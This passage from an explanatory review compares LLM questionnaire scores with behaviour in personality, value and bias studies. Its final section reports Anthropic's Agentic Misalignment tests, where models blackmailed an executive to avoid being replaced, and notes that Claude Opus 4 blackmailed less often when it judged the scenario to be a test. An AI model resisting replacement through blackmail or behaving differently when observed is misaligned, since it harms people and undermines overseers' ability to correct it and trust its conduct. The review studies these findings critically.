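The ratio is about 2.06. If the other four lists show no difference, the overall score is (2.06 + 4) ÷ 5 = 1.21. The models in the study scored between 1.42 and 1.75. Part of the apparent sexism could therefore come from English grammar, and some of the differences between models could come from how often they used pronouns.

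The models gave such similar moral advice that even a good questionnaire could not easily predict how they would rank. Every model upheld authority in only 23% to 34% of the relevant dilemmas, and the ranges for the other foundations were also fairly narrow.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women or Black people triggers a model's safety training, while a request to write a letter or suggest a flat does not. If so, a questionnaire on prejudice mostly measures how well a developer has trained the model to answer such questions.

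### Personality and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, asked the same question about personality. They gave 12 instruction-trained models, from small Llama and Qwen versions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and working towards goals). The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

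- In a card game, they decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, which measured risk-taking.
- They matched words such as "good" and "bad" to names typical of different social groups, which measured stereotyping.
- They answered factual questions and rated their confidence twice. This gave two measures of honesty: whether the confidence fitted the accuracy, and whether it stayed the same on review.
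- They answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Changing the answer counted as sycophancy.

Earlier research on people supplied the predictions. Agreeable people, for example, conform more to others' opinions, and people with more self-control take fewer risks.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the traits and tasks were unrelated, about 5% of the links would reach significance by chance. Some links may therefore exist but differ from those in people. Testing the same few models repeatedly may also have made chance patterns look significant.

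Larger models matched the human pattern somewhat more often. Their questionnaire answers were related to their behavior in the same direction as in humans 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3's figure was reliably above chance.

These percentages for single models address a narrower question than this section does. Each model took the questionnaires and tasks 27 times, with different system prompts, temperatures and random samples. The analysis accounted for the prompt and the temperature, so most of the remaining variation between runs was random. Random variation in a model's answers could be unrelated to its behaviour even if more agreeable models were, on average, more sycophantic. The analyses that pooled the models come closer to testing for that kind of difference between models. They also found few consistent patterns, but they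 included only 12 models.

### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' answers about a value with the actions they chose when it was at stake. The study covered 56 values from Schwartz's theory in each of 132 settings, which paired 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, religion and health. The model first answered whether it agreed with the value. In a separate prompt, it chose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The researchers averaged the answers over eight wordings of each question.

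They reported "substantial" gaps in all seven models, based on a statistic called the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × both rejected ÷ (2 × both rejected + mismatches)

"Both rejected" counts the cases where the model disagreed with the value and also chose the action against it. An F1 of 1 means a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini.

This measure excludes the most common outcome, in which a model agrees with a value and acts on it. Between 81% and 86% of each model's choices matched its stated values. The table gives the breakdown for two models over 7,392 comparisons. The first two rows are approximate because they are calculated from the published F1 scores and mismatches.

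| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the value, chose the action for it | 5,510 | 5,820 |
| Disagreed with the value, chose the action against it | 740 | 155 |
| Agreed with the value, chose the action against it | 415 | 36 |
| Disagreed with the value, chose the action for it | 729 | 1,385 |
| Share that matched | 84.5% | 80.8% |
| F1 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o-mini's stated values were more useful for predicting its choices than GPT-3.5-turbo's, although the two models' choices matched their stated values at similar rates. GPT-4o-mini chose the action expressing a value about 93% of the time when it had agreed with the value and 50% of the time when it had not. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the figures were about 99% and 90%, so it nearly always picked the action that expressed the value, whatever it had said before.

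The gap also varied by country. GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 0.67 for settings in the United States and 0.47 for those in the Philippines.

But the "actions" in this study are closer to questionnaire items than to behaviour. The model only chooses between two written descriptions, which were generated with another prompt to illustrate the value. In one mismatch, a model rejected "social power" at work in India, then chose a description of someone who makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and sets deadlines. Many people who dislike the idea of power over others would also choose that description, because it fits an ordinary manager's job. Some of the mismatches may therefore come from how the descriptions represent the values.

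Shen and colleagues took the idea of a gap between values and actions from research on people, who also often fail to act on the values they state. None of these studies gave people the same tasks as the models, so the studies can show that a model's scores predict its behaviour poorly, but not how much worse they are at this than a person's scores.

### Building a test from real conversations

One possible fix is to replace abstract statements with the kind of text that models produce. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses 104 questions that people had asked chatbots, Reddit users or the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each, making 520 items. Respondents read the question and the reply, then rate how similar the reply is to their own thoughts.

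To determine which value each reply expressed, the researchers had 681 people rate the replies, about 46 for each, and fill in a Schwartz questionnaire, rather than judging this themselves. If people who scored high on security tended to identify with a reply, it became an item for security. Intuitive labels turned out to be unreliable. When the researchers checked a sample of texts from two older collections in the same way, only 5% of the labels in one and 10% in the other agreed with the ratings.

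The researchers tested 5,200 correlations between 520 items and ten values, and kept the 549 that were both stronger than 0.3 and statistically significant. With 46 raters, about 4% of the 5,200, or more than 200, would pass by chance. A sizeable minority of the 549 links could therefore be accidental, although averaging many items reduces their effect.

Across 44 models, benevolence, security and self-direction scored highest, and power, achievement and tradition scored lowest. The low rating for power agrees with most results from Schwartz questionnaires. Universalism usually ranked near the top on those questionnaires but roughly in the middle here, so its high rank may depend on their abstract wording.

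*Value Portrait* makes the items more realistic but still asks a model what it thinks of a reply. A model could rate a blunt reply as unlike its own thoughts and then write one like it. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) instead uses the probability that a model would generate a reply as a stand-in for its behaviour. It also examines a weakness it calls item transparency, where an item makes it obvious what the test is measuring. A statement about wanting power is more transparent than a reply to someone's question about a family quarrel.

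### When a prompt changes both

The best evidence for a link between scores and behaviour comes from persona prompts. When Jiang and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 written portraits, its questionnaire scores changed, and readers could usually recognise the intended trait in its essays. Serapio-García and colleagues found something similar when models wrote social media posts in character. Further training can also change both scores and behaviour. Feng and colleagues found that training models on partisan text changed their political scores and how they classified misinformation.

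These results show that a persona prompt can affect both questionnaire scores and behaviour, but not that the scores predict behaviour without such a prompt. A model told to be talkative can follow that instruction both when it rates itself and when it writes a post, so anyone who knows the prompt can predict the post without the score. Without a persona, the two tasks share no such instruction, and any link between them would have to come from the model itself.

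Personas also produce much larger score differences than those between ordinary models. A prompt can move a score from one end of the scale to the other, while the default scores of two assistants may differ by a few tenths of a point. A link between scores and behavior that is clear across extreme personas may therefore be too weak to predict how two ordinary assistants will differ.

Even a persona does not always change behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues told models to be agreeable, then tested how well different measures revealed which models had received the instruction. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had the persona by about 50, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only about 1.03. The effect on sycophancy was small for all three wordings of the persona they tried. A persona meant to increase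 self-regulation raised the questionnaire score but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in the card game.

The results may differ because of the tasks. A character description directly affects an essay's style but gives little guidance on how many cards to turn over. Essays and social media posts are also more like a questionnaire, since in all three the model describes a character in words.

### From questionnaires to simulated jobs

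For safety researchers, a wrong prediction could have serious consequences. Perez and colleagues asked models whether they wanted to avoid being shut down, and warned against taking the answers at face value. The answers don't show what a model would do if it could prevent a shutdown. An answer accepting shutdown may only be the reply the model learned was approved, and an answer resisting it may repeat a familiar story about robots.

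From 2025, researchers increasingly tested this by giving models a simulated job with tools, such as an email account, and recording what they did. Anthropic's well-known *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several companies this way. In its main scenario, a model managed email at an invented company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Nobody told the model to protect itself or suggested blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures don't estimate how often models would resort to blackmail in normal use.

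Such a test has a clear advantage over a questionnaire because it records what the model did, such as whether it sent the threat. Researchers don't have to assume that "agree" means the same to a model as to a person. The scenario also doesn't name the trait it tests, so it can reveal behaviour that a model would reject if asked about it directly, much as the housing task revealed unequal treatment by models with low scores for racism.

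A questionnaire covers many situations in a few minutes, while a simulated job covers only one in detail, and changing a few of those details can change the result. A high rate of blackmail in one invented company therefore does not measure a general trait such as "ruthlessness". To show that a model has such a trait, researchers would need many different scenarios and evidence that the same models behave badly across them, which is the standard the personality questionnaires failed to meet.

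Recognising a test can distort both methods. Salecha and colleagues found that models gave more flattering answers when they could tell they were taking a personality test. In a variation of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. A model might instead behave worse in an artificial scenario if it treats the scenario as fiction and chooses the most dramatic ending.
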